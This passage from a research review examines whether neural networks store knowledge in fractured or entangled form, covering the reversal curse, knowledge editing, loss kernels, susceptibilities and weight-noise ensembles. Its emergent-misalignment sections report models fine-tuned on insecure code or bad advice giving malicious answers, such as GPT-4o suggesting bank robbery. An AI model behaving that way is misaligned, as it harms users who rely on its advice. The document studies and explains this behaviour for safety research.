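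The paper also tested GPT-4 on real people. GPT-4 named a parent in 79% of requests about 1,000 celebrities, giving 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it named the child in only 33% of those pairs, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. This is weaker evidence than the test with invented celebrities, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4's training may also have taught it to avoid revealing personal information, although Llama-1 models without such training showed the same pattern.

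The failure looks like fracture because the model seems to store one fact as two one-way associations, which it must learn separately. Yet a model that reads "A is B" in its prompt easily infers "B is A". It can therefore reverse a statement, but the fine-tuning did not engage that ability. The training loss for a name-first sentence measures how well the model predicts the description from the name, but not the reverse, so nothing pushes SGD to store the fact in a form that works both ways.

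Later work confirms that the training procedure matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, answered about 80% of reversed questions correctly, while Llama answered none correctly. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both normal and reverse order, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions.

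Neither remedy shows that the model now stores each fact once. Training in both directions could teach it two separate associations, much as training on positive and negative x gives the V network with a and b two matching arms. An experimenter could test this by changing a fact in one direction only and checking whether it also changes in the other.

### Edits and their consequences

Knowledge editing comes close to that experiment. An editing method changes a model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to one factual question. ROME, for example, calculates a small change to the weights of a chosen layer. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, and MEND trains a second network to turn ordinary gradients into more local edits.

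*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests how editing one fact in a model affects its answers about related facts. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also identify Prince as Carminowe's sibling, and it should give the same answer when a question uses the name Prince Roger Nelson. It should still correctly identify Prince's mother, and Tyka Nelson as his sister. The benchmark therefore checks for missing changes, as in fracture, and unwanted changes, as in entanglement.

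Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and related questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. Average accuracy for the three editing methods ranged from 38% to 66% across models and types of fact. Both kinds of failure were common in the GPT-2 results.

| Test on GPT-2 | MEND (%) | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow logically from the edit change | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
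| The new fact combines with facts about its object | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| The new fact combines with facts about other subjects | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Unrelated facts about the same subject stay the same | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

Cohen and colleagues classified 200 of ROME's failures on related questions in each of three models and found that only 20.5% to 27% were the model's old answers. The rest were other wrong answers, statements that the answer was unknown, or unrelated text. If the only problem were that copies of the old fact remained elsewhere in the network, the models should have kept giving their old answers. Most failed edits instead changed the related facts in the wrong way, so the results are poor evidence of separate, untouched copies.

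A control without editing suggests that the editing methods cause much of the failure. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. This scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on LLaMA. LLaMA could therefore infer many consequences of a new fact, even though ROME did not store the fact in a way that allowed this.

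*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes the unwanted changes mainly to correlations among a model's hidden states, which need not match which facts people consider related. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) examines whether a measure called GradSim tracks how well an edit spreads. If such measures predict the damage from an edit, that is better evidence of entanglement than the damage alone, because a crude edit can also harm a well-organised model.

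### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered the best-known case of a learned change spreading too far. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, and 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. The lower figure better indicates how broad the change was.

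Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The difference was the apparent reason for writing the code, so neither the flawed code alone nor fine-tuning in general explains the misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Reinforcement learning, which gives a model only a score for each answer, also produced the effect when the score rewarded wrong advice. Wang and colleagues take this as a hint that the training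 draws on a representation the model already has.

According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and co-authors (2025) looked for that representation by averaging the difference in internal activity between a model's misaligned and aligned answers, which gave them a single direction. Shifting an aligned model's activity along this direction made the model misaligned. Removing it from several misaligned models that had been trained in different ways made them better behaved.

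Wang and colleagues found something similar using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that decomposes hidden states into many candidate features, few of them active at once. One feature, which normally responds to toxic speech by disreputable characters, became more active in every broadly misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening the feature in the misaligned models made them less so.

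Training on different topics may change the same components of a model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a small model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. They ranked the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how strongly each pushed the model towards misaligned answers. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies. In the finance model, restoring the original output of the top five heads cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%, whereas the rate was 55.3% when random heads were restored. The effect was weaker in the medical model, where the rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9%, compared with 33.5% for random heads. These tests used only nine prompts.

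### A unified trait or a fault

Emergent misalignment could be a sign of entanglement, since writing secure code and giving decent advice about money seem like independent abilities, but it could also come from a change to one trait that properly affects both. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is more likely than most people to give malicious advice, and learning that connection would help a model predict text. If the model represents the speaker's character once and uses that representation everywhere, training on insecure code could shift it in the same way that changing k moves both arms of the V. Broad transfer would then be evidence of a unified representation, even though the resulting behavior is harmful.

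The security-course control supports this reading. If code and character relied on the same entangled representations, learning to write flawed code should harm the model's other answers to a similar degree, whatever the reason for writing it. But when GPT-4o learned to write such code for a security course, its answers elsewhere stayed mostly normal. Nadaf did not find the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model, where 1.8% to 5.2% of judged answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

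Nadaf's interventions give better support. Before any harmful training, Nadaf compared the model's internal activity on identical responses when the prompt described the speaker as reckless or careful. The difference occupied much the same small subspace for four unrelated topics. Removing this subspace during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random one of the same size changed nothing. Removing the shared subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which fits the idea that this behaviour and the misaligned answers came from one trait.

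In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such traits. In four open models, they found features that could raise or lower misalignment, then searched a million web documents for text connected with those features. The search kept returning stories about villains and domination. A model could plausibly learn from such stories that many kinds of bad behaviour go together.

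Misalignment looks more like several related traits than a single one. Wang and colleagues found ten features that strongly affected it, several of them related to sarcasm, and different training data activated them in different proportions. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control and privacy violations, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful training might weaken a model's ability to keep different characters apart, as well as shifting its usual character towards a harmful one. This loss would be damage to the representation, but an evaluation that counts only malicious answers could not distinguish it from a change in one trait. The paper proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving how it answers questionnaires in other characters. If the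 model still becomes broadly misaligned, the shift in character does not depend on losing the ability to keep characters apart.

### Separating the model from the training

Fine-tuning can create connections as well as reveal them. Rozner and Shain's untrained models are a good control for this, and their short training leaves little time for new structure to form, whereas training on thousands of examples of insecure code leaves much more. Nadaf therefore calculated the effect of the first training step alone. A step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7% more strongly than a step on the educational version, and the first-step measurements correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with changes later in training. But after adjusting for gradient size, a step on harmless chat pushed the model in the same direction more strongly than either. The first step therefore shows a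 small effect of intent on top of a much larger effect that Nadaf does not explain.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before the narrow training helped to predict how aligned its answer to each question would be afterwards. This is some further evidence that the model's earlier structure matters.

The learning rate and the number of steps also affect the result. Too high a rate can wreck a model's behaviour, while too low a rate may produce no measurable transfer. Rozner and Shain chose the settings that best separated the classes on a different set of sentences, and the best learning rate for GPT-BERT was 500 times higher for suffixes than for word senses. Their scores therefore show how much structure the method can find at a favourable setting. A low score at one arbitrary setting would be weak evidence of fracture.

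The choice of which weights to train can matter just as much. Many of these studies use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices limits how many independent directions the change can take. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that broad misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter model fell almost to zero as the rank rose from 1 to 64, with the same training data. The apparent link between code and character therefore depended on the rank. One explanation is that a low-rank change has too few directions to encode a narrow habit, so it shifts a general trait instead.

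*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured rates of misalignment can change substantially when a different judge or threshold scores the same answers, and that they may not separate malice from a general loss of ability. Rapid recovery from misalignment can also look like one trait moving back when it has another cause. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated misalignment with 35 short training steps on secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found similarly rapid recovery in its own experiments, but traced most of it to differences in the length of the training answers.

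Transfer results can be ambiguous even when the training works as intended. Strong transfer does not prove that a model stores something only once, as the rescaled V network illustrates. Weak transfer is also ambiguous when the update rule does not push the model to generalise, as in the reversal curse. If the model succeeds when the same fact is in the prompt, that shows it can draw the inference, but not how it stores facts it learned in training.

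Someone also has to decide which changes ought to spread. Rozner and Shain found more transfer between "square" as a shape and "square" as a place in a town than between either and the company called Square. Many town squares are roughly square, so a good representation might well connect those two senses, though a strict experimenter might call the transfer entanglement. Cohen and colleagues wrote their rules by hand for 54 kinds of relation before testing any edits, so the results could not influence the choice. Even so, they give Lionel Messi's country of residence as something that might change with his team, but a footballer can live across the border from his club.

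## Which outputs move together when weights are perturbed

Fine-tuning moves a model's weights in a direction that depends on the training example. An experimenter can instead change the weights at random many times and record which answers get better or worse together. If two answers depend on the same weights, a change that affects one should usually affect the other. This method corresponds to the skull's weight sweeps, but the experimenter compares lists of losses instead of pictures. A language model's loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token.

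### The loss kernel

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, reduce this idea to one number for each pair of examples, z and z′:

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)].

ℓ(z; w) is the loss on example z when the model has weights w, and the covariance is computed across many perturbed versions of w. The table shows invented losses for three prompts under four perturbations.

| Prompt | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Mean | Covariance with pencils |
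|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| Capital of France | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The covariance of pencils and chickens is the average, across perturbations, of the product of the two prompts' deviations from their mean losses: (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.06) / 4 = 0.04. Dividing by both standard deviations gives a correlation of 0.89. A model with a single adding procedure could produce these numbers. If it had one procedure for stationery and another for animals, the covariance between the first two prompts should be close to zero. If addition were entangled with geography, the last covariance would probably differ from zero, in either direction.

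For very small perturbations, the kernel depends only on gradients. Let g and g′ be the gradients of the two losses at the trained weights, and add independent noise with mean zero and variance σ² to every weight. If δ is the vector of all this noise, each loss changes by about the inner product of its gradient with δ. Noise in different weights averages out, which leaves

K(z, z′) ≈ E[(gᵀδ)(δᵀg′)] = σ² gᵀg′.

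This is the inner product that determines transfer after a tiny step of SGD, so for small changes, noise tests and transfer tests measure much the same thing, and agreement between them is not independent confirmation. When a model is almost certain of a correct answer, the gradient of its loss is close to zero, so the covariances are tiny and hard to estimate.

### Why the loss has to stay low

Adding plain noise to a large model can damage everything at once, in which case all the losses rise together. Adam and colleagues also want to avoid sensitivities that merely reflect how the weights happen to be scaled. They therefore sample weights from the distribution

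p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w)) · exp(−γ‖w − w*‖² / 2),

where L(w) is the total loss on the training data and w* is the trained setting. The first factor makes weights with a high loss unlikely, and the second keeps the samples near the trained model. The numbers β and γ set the strength of each.

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at the trained weights w* and takes many small steps. Each step moves the weights down the gradient of the loss on a random batch of data, pulls them back towards w*, and adds random noise. At intervals, the experimenter records the loss on every example of interest.

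The two V networks illustrate what the low-loss requirement can do. Suppose the training data are the points at x = 1 and x = −1, and the loss is half the squared error. Network A's outputs at the two points always move together. For the rescaled version of network B, the correlation between the two outputs under the distribution above is

99γ / (4β + 101γ).

| β divided by γ | Network A | Network B, rescaled |
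|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain noise) | 1 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.02 |

The networks are barely distinguishable under plain noise but clearly different when sampling strongly favours low loss. The parameter that moves B's arms apart has little effect on the loss, so it varies widely under SGLD once the pull towards w* is weak enough. Low-loss sampling can therefore correct a misleading choice of scale, but only if the loss outweighs that pull. In a real network, the balance between the two varies by direction, and an experimenter cannot easily check every direction.

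Adam and colleagues prove that if two tasks use entirely separate weights, the covariance between their examples is zero. The total loss is then a sum of one term per task, so p(w) factors and the two sets of weights vary independently. Zero covariance does not imply separate weights, however, because two tasks can share weights and still have orthogonal gradients. Adam and colleagues also doubt that deep networks keep their mechanisms in separate weights, because many units are polysemantic.

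### Modular arithmetic and ImageNet

Their first experiment used a small transformer trained on addition and division modulo 97. They computed the kernel for 10,000 problems, half addition and half division. Covariances between an addition problem and a division problem clustered tightly around zero, while those between two problems of the same kind were often much larger. A map of the correlations showed one group for each operation, plus a small third group of problems in which zero is divided by another number.

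Separate mechanisms would produce this result, but the design allows a simpler explanation. To encourage separate mechanisms, Adam and colleagues gave each operation its own set of tokens, so only problems with the same operation could share token vectors. The different vectors might account for some of the separation even if the operations shared the layers in between. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the model's circuits well enough to say whether its mechanisms are separate. A closer test of fracture would teach the model addition twice, in two vocabularies, and check whether the outputs in one covary with those in the other.

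A split can be harmless, as in the small group of zero problems. Zero divided by any nonzero number is zero, so it makes sense for a model to handle those problems with a shortcut. This would still count as fracture if all division were treated as one concept.

The second experiment used Inception-v1, an image classifier, and 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Photographs whose losses moved together tended to belong to related categories in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. Animals separated from objects, and dogs, birds and insects each formed their own group. An untrained network showed almost no such structure. During training, the split between animals and objects appeared first, followed by finer groups.

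Both the labels and the noise settings affected these results. Noise in the final layer moves all images with the same label up or down together, whatever happens in earlier layers. Adam and colleagues could recover the labels perfectly from an untrained model after ten steps of SGLD, so they removed links between images with the same label before drawing their map. An image's closest neighbours tended to match it in colour at low values of γ and in category at high values. Kernels computed at different high values were similar, which is reassuring. But if an experimenter chooses γ because it produces sensible categories, those categories can't be treated as a discovery about the network.

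In a variation on this experiment that is more relevant to fracture, Adam and colleagues included 1,000 deliberately mislabelled images in the classifier's training data, which it had to memorise. When the weights were perturbed, the losses on these images varied about twice as much as those on ordinary images (2.14 against 1.11), and the mislabelled images formed a separate group. Ranking images by this variance alone separated mislabelled from ordinary images with an AUC of 0.958. A similar test might help distinguish memorised answers from fracture in the grade-school word problems.

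### How one part of a model responds

The loss kernel compares two examples but doesn't show where in the network they are connected. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare an example with one component of the model, usually an attention head. They define a susceptibility as the component's first-order response to a small shift in the training data, such as slightly more legal text.

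To calculate it, let a fraction h of the data come from the new source, and let Lʰ(w) be the resulting average loss. Let φ(w) measure how much the usual average loss rises when only the chosen component's weights change. Then average φ over nearby weights, giving each setting the weight exp(−nβLʰ(w)), where n is the number of training examples:

⟨φ⟩ₕ = Σ φ(w) exp(−nβLʰ(w)) / Σ exp(−nβLʰ(w)).

The factor that keeps w near the trained weights is also present, but it does not depend on h. Write ΔL for the loss on the new source minus the usual loss. Raising h slightly from zero multiplies each exponential by about 1 − nβhΔL(w). The top of the fraction then falls by nβh⟨φΔL⟩, relative to the original total at the bottom, while the bottom falls by a share nβh⟨ΔL⟩. The rate of change is therefore −nβ(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩), and dividing by nβ gives the susceptibility:

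χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL].

So the experimenter can predict the response to new data by perturbing the existing model, without training on that data. Replacing φ with the loss on one example and ΔL with the loss on another gives the negative of the loss kernel.

The new source can be as small as a single token in a particular context. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average from its values. A negative result means that changes to the head that make the token less probable also tend to raise the overall loss, so the head probably helps predict the token. A positive result suggests that the head hinders that prediction.

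Baker and colleagues tried this on a transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. One pattern, shared by all the heads, explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, and mainly separated the starts of words from their ends. The next pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it picked out exactly the five heads that earlier work had linked to induction, which means continuing a sequence by repeating what followed the same token earlier in the text. The result held in all four training runs they examined.

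Recovering a known circuit is good evidence that susceptibilities respond to internal structure. The percentages are also a reason for caution, because nearly all the variation came from a pattern common to every head. In a comparison of two heads on two kinds of text, susceptibilities were almost uncorrelated with the change in loss when the head was removed. Baker and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the two methods provide different information. Conclusions about which examples a head treats alike may therefore depend on the method.

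### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They took 780,000 tokens in context from 13 kinds of text, including computer code, court opinions and emails, and calculated 32 susceptibilities for each token, one per component. They linked each token to the 45 with the most similar susceptibilities and searched for clusters of tokens with many links to each other and few to other tokens. They found 510 clusters. In a random sample of 30, most had a single theme that covered more than 90% of their tokens.

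Many clusters group tokens by role rather than spelling. Asterisks used for multiplication fall in different clusters from those that mark italics, and opening quotation marks are separate from closing ones. Conversely, one cluster contains the letters h, u, y, o and w used as variables after a multiplication sign.

To compare the clusters with features found by direct inspection, Gordon and colleagues used sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M, because none were available for Pythia-14M. They examined up to 30 examples from each cluster. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on the target token, compared with the surrounding text, in at least 80% of those examples. They found a match for 259 clusters (50.8%). Most of the matched features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters, so the matches are fairly specific.

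A match shows that two methods pick out similar tokens, but not that the model handles those tokens with one mechanism. Many clusters contain a single token, such as an opening bracket in a particular setting, which a feature could detect without representing anything more abstract. The unmatched half is equally hard to interpret because, as Gordon and colleagues note, several autoencoder features usually respond to the same token, while their own search puts each token in at most one cluster.

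Some of the splits between clusters may be fracture. The letters s and t, used as variables after a multiplication sign, are in a different cluster from h, u, y, o and w. Three clusters with almost identical descriptions contain the word "and" in lists, and all three match the same autoencoder feature. The model may handle these cases separately, or the search may have created the splits. The search removes each cluster it finds before looking for the next, so the remains of one large group can become a second cluster. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by directly measuring the covariance between tokens from different clusters.

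Gordon and colleagues also checked whether the clusters reappear in five larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Tokens that clustered together in the smallest model stayed much closer together in the larger ones than random sets of tokens did. But the number of clusters found in new searches fell from 358 in the 31-million-parameter model to 249 in the largest. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling gets harder and distances get noisier as models grow, and that larger models respond to many more patterns, which may blur the clusters. The drop therefore does not show that larger models unify more of what they learn.

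Gordon and colleagues repeated the Pythia-14M analysis with plain Gaussian noise and no low-loss requirement. They found 288 clusters instead of 510, and opening and closing quotation marks were no longer separated. Someone who used only plain noise might conclude that the model doesn't distinguish them. They regard the richer clusters from low-loss sampling as a sign that it captures more of the model's structure. That is plausible, although clusters that make sense to people may not match the model's mechanisms.

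### Testing for fracture and entanglement

None of these three papers was meant to test for fractured or entangled representations, but the loss kernel and susceptibilities could both be used to look for them. Fracture would appear in the loss kernel as examples of one concept whose losses do not move together, and in susceptibilities as examples of one concept that depend on different components. Entanglement would appear as covariance between examples that should be independent, or as similar susceptibilities across all the components.

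Susceptibilities are a coarse test for fracture and entanglement. Two procedures could use different weights within the same attention heads and still have similar susceptibilities, which would hide the fracture and might look like entanglement. Measuring susceptibilities also requires perturbing chosen parts of the network, so it falls somewhere between indirect evidence and direct inspection.

Shared vocabulary is a serious alternative explanation for covariance. The pencil and chicken questions both have the answer 9, so noise in the stored vector for "9" would move their losses together even if the model used separate procedures to add stationery and animals. One control is a question with the same answer but no addition, such as how many lives a cat proverbially has. If the model has one adding procedure, the loss on the pencil question should covary more with the loss on the chicken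 question than with the loss on the cat question. Testing many sums with different answers would also help.

Difficulty can have a similar effect. If noise weakens a model generally, its losses on hard questions may all rise together, even if the questions are unrelated. Gordon and colleagues reduce this problem by removing the pattern common to all tokens before they search for clusters, but this could also remove real entanglement if it affected nearly everything the model does. A safer design would compare related and unrelated questions on which the unperturbed model has similar losses.

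Low covariance also needs controls. Successive SGLD samples resemble one another, so a short run may explore only a few directions and miss the weights that two examples share. Baker and colleagues say that the effect of SGLD's settings on susceptibilities is still poorly understood. An experimenter should first confirm that the method detects sharing where it almost certainly exists, such as between two paraphrases of the same question.

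Both methods require access to the model's weights and a lot of computing. The ImageNet kernel took three hours on four A100 processors, but the same set of samples was used for every pair of images. Computing susceptibilities requires a separate set for each component. Baker and colleagues put the cost at about $2,000 for one saved copy of Pythia-410M and $5,000 for one of Pythia-1.4B, each with 384 attention heads. They see no obstacle to sampling from models with 10 billion parameters, but they expect larger models to need more sophisticated analysis. Gordon and colleagues leave open whether the method will work on frontier models.

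## What random weight changes and weight removal do to task performance

Experimenters can also add random noise to all of a model's weights and score the altered copies on ordinary benchmarks, which is simpler than the low-loss sampling behind the loss kernel and susceptibilities. Gan and Isola (2026) did this in *Neural Thickets* with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Many altered copies of the larger models beat the original at some task, and Gan and Isola report that the copies that improved most at one task tended to get worse at others. This pattern might reveal which abilities share weights, but they do not present it as a test for fractured or entangled representations, and several other things could produce it.

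### Counting the better copies

Gan and Isola define a model's solution density as the probability that random noise improves its score on a task by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

Here θ is the list of trained weights, s is the score, and ε is independent Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.005, added to each weight. When m = 0, δ is the share of altered copies that score at least as high as the original.

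The experiment used 500 randomly changed copies of each model. On GSM8K, the share of copies with improved accuracy rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. The share of copies that improved by larger margins, such as 5%, also rose with model size.

If noise only changed which borderline questions a model got right, without making it better or worse on average, about half the noisy copies would match or beat the original. The largest model's density of 60% is somewhat above that level, while the smallest model's is far below it. Much of the trend may therefore come from larger models tolerating noise better. This tolerance doesn't show that their representations are well organised, because duplicated units can also reduce the effect of noise, as they did in Braun and colleagues'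 tests.

Gan and Isola then used these copies in a method called RandOpt. It generates up to 5,000 copies, scores each on 200 training questions, keeps the best 50 and takes their most common answer to each new question. With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on Countdown from 10.8% to 63.6%. RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement-learning methods that used the same amount of computing.

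### Measuring specialisation

To find out whether the better copies were better at everything, Gan and Isola tested 500 copies on seven tasks: four sets of maths problems, Python programming, putting the sentences of a story in order, and classifying chemical reactions. They ranked the copies on each task and calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of tasks. Their measure, spectral discordance, is one minus the average correlation:

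D = 1 − [1 / M(M − 1)] Σ Cⱼₖ,

where M is the number of tasks, Cⱼₖ is the correlation between tasks j and k, and the sum covers every j and k that differ. The table shows invented ranks for four copies on three tasks, with 4 as the best.

| Copy | Number puzzles | Word problems | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Fourth | 1 | 2 | 3 |

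The correlation is 0.6 between number puzzles and word problems, and −0.8 between chemistry and each of the others. The average is (0.6 − 0.8 − 0.8) / 3 = −0.33, so D is 1.33.

D is 0 if all the tasks rank the copies in the same order and 1 if the correlations average zero. It exceeds 1 only when the average is negative, and its maximum is M / (M − 1), or about 1.17 for seven tasks.

Gan and Isola found that D rose steadily with model size and concluded that the copies around large models are specialists. But they treat a value near 1 as a sign of specialists, and unrelated rankings across tasks are enough to produce that value. If the rankings are unrelated, a copy that improves at one task is no more likely than any other to do badly at the next. The copies are also ranked only against one another, so a copy could beat the original at every task and still rank low on some.

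Chance also pushes D towards 1. Suppose the copies' true abilities on different tasks are perfectly correlated, but 80% of the variation in each task's scores comes from luck with the particular questions. The measured correlation will then be about 0.2, and D about 0.8.

General damage instead lowers D. When noise seriously harms a small model, the worst-hit copies should rank low on every task, which makes the correlations positive. Larger models suffer less of this damage, so D could rise with size even if the copies became no more specialised. Gan and Isola also used K-means to sort the copies into clusters with different strengths, but K-means splits any data into a preset number of clusters.

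### Separable abilities, interference or neither

Even a reliable value of D would be ambiguous, as the small V-shaped networks show. Suppose one task rewards a steeper right arm and another rewards a steeper left arm. Noise in k changes both arms together, while independent noise in a and b changes them separately. If the V can also move up and down, with one weight for its slope and another for its height, independent noise in these two weights changes slope and height separately.

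| Network | What the two tasks reward | D | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared weight, k | Steeper right arm; steeper left arm | 0 | Unified |
| Separate weights, a and b | Steeper right arm; steeper left arm | 1 | Fractured |
| One weight for slope, another for height | Steeper V; higher V | 1 | Factored |

Whether a discordance of 1 is a fault therefore depends on whether the two tasks should share a procedure. Seven tasks make 21 pairs, and six of these pair one set of maths problems with another. Low correlations within those six might be a sign of fracture, but a well-organised model should have low correlations between chemistry and story order. Averaging all 21 pairs hides this difference. For small noise, each correlation also depends on the same overlap of gradients as the covariance of losses, so averaging the maths pairs separately would give a rough version of the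 loss kernel.

Negative correlations would be better evidence of interference, but they can also come from differences in answer format. In Gan and Isola's prompts, the final answer goes after four hash signs for three of the maths sets, and between tags for Countdown and the chemistry task. A copy of the model that writes hash signs more readily could score higher on the first three and lower on the other two without any change in its maths or chemistry ability.

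Gan and Isola measured how much of RandOpt's gain on GSM8K came from answer format, using Qwen2.5 3B. Correcting wrong answers added 12.3 percentage points, and putting already correct answers into the required format added 19.0. If answers must be in that format to count, the original model's score works out at about 56%, compared with 79.8% in their main results, so the share of the gain that comes from format depends heavily on how strictly format is marked.

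A smaller experiment by Gan and Isola suggests another source of specialists. They trained a network to continue several kinds of curve, including straight lines, sine waves and square waves. When they gave it the start of a straight line, copies with random noise added to their weights continued it in many different ways, and some did so better than the original. When the network had trained only on straight lines, the original was already nearly perfect and its copies hardly differed. Where the network had learned several ways to continue the line, noise seems to have pushed it towards one of them. This explanation doesn't require a separate module for each kind of curve or harmful interference between them.

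### Random preferences in a frozen model

If the gains come from tipping close decisions, it might be possible to get them without changing the weights. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, tested this by adding random numbers to a model's logits:

ℓᵢ = ℓ + σεᵢ,

where ℓ lists the logits for the whole vocabulary, εᵢ holds one random number per token, and σ sets their size. Each version i keeps the same numbers for every question and every step of its answer. The rest of the procedure follows RandOpt, with 200 questions to select the best 50 versions and a vote among them.

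σ was 2 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A random number of 1 then multiplies a token's odds relative to an unaffected token by e², or about 7.4. The table gives the results on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems.

| Method | Versions tried | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 63.3 |
| Weight noise | 1,000 | 74.7 |
| Weight noise | 5,000 | 80.7 |
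| Random logit biases | 1,000 | 81.3 |
| Vote among ordinary random samples | 1 | 77.7 |

The difference between 81.3% and 74.7% overstates the advantage of logit biases, since weight noise did almost as well with 5,000 attempts. In a broader comparison that used Gan and Isola's code and gave both methods 5,000 attempts, Dufour and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each method did better on three of the other six. Logit biases therefore work about as well as weight noise, which is enough to show that large gains do not require any change inside the network.

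Voting explains how weak variants can perform well as a group, even if none of them is an expert. If three variants each answer 70% of questions correctly and make independent errors, the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

Dufour and colleagues also tested whether selected copies of the OLMo model, made by adding random noise to its weights, were experts at Countdown. The best copy gained 11 points on the questions used to select it but only 2.4 points on new ones. In another test on new questions, selected copies averaged 69.7%, random copies 69.4% and the original 67.7%. Luck could explain most of the gain on the selection questions. If scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the best of several thousand equally good copies would typically score 10 or 11 points above their average.

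The chemistry results are another reason to be careful about calling a copy a specialist. In the broader comparison, weight noise and logit biases each raised Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy from 7.0% to 31.9%, which is exactly the score of a program that always names the most common type of reaction.

### What the first-order explanation covers

Dufour and colleagues explain the similarity between the two methods with a first-order approximation. For small noise, the logits after a weight change are roughly

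ℓ(x; θ + σε) ≈ ℓ(x; θ) + σJ(x)ε,

where J(x) lists how fast each logit changes with each weight on prompt x. Noise anywhere in the network therefore ends up as a shift in the logits. This fits another of their results, in which noise in a single component of the first layer recovered at least 85% of the Countdown gain.

The first-order approximation was tested on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct at positions where weight noise changed the model's most probable token. With noise of 0.001 per weight, the size used in most of the experiments, it predicted the new token correctly 89.7% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured discordance at 0.005, although on different models. The first-order explanation therefore fits small-noise ensembles well, but there is little reason to expect it to explain the discordance results.

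Even where the approximation works, a weight change shifts the logits by an amount that varies with the prompt, unlike a fixed logit bias. J(x) depends on the prompt and on every layer, so two prompts that rely on the same weights tend to get related shifts. The loss kernel uses these relations. Weight noise can therefore still help show how a model is organised internally, although the success of a voting ensemble is a poor way to extract this information.

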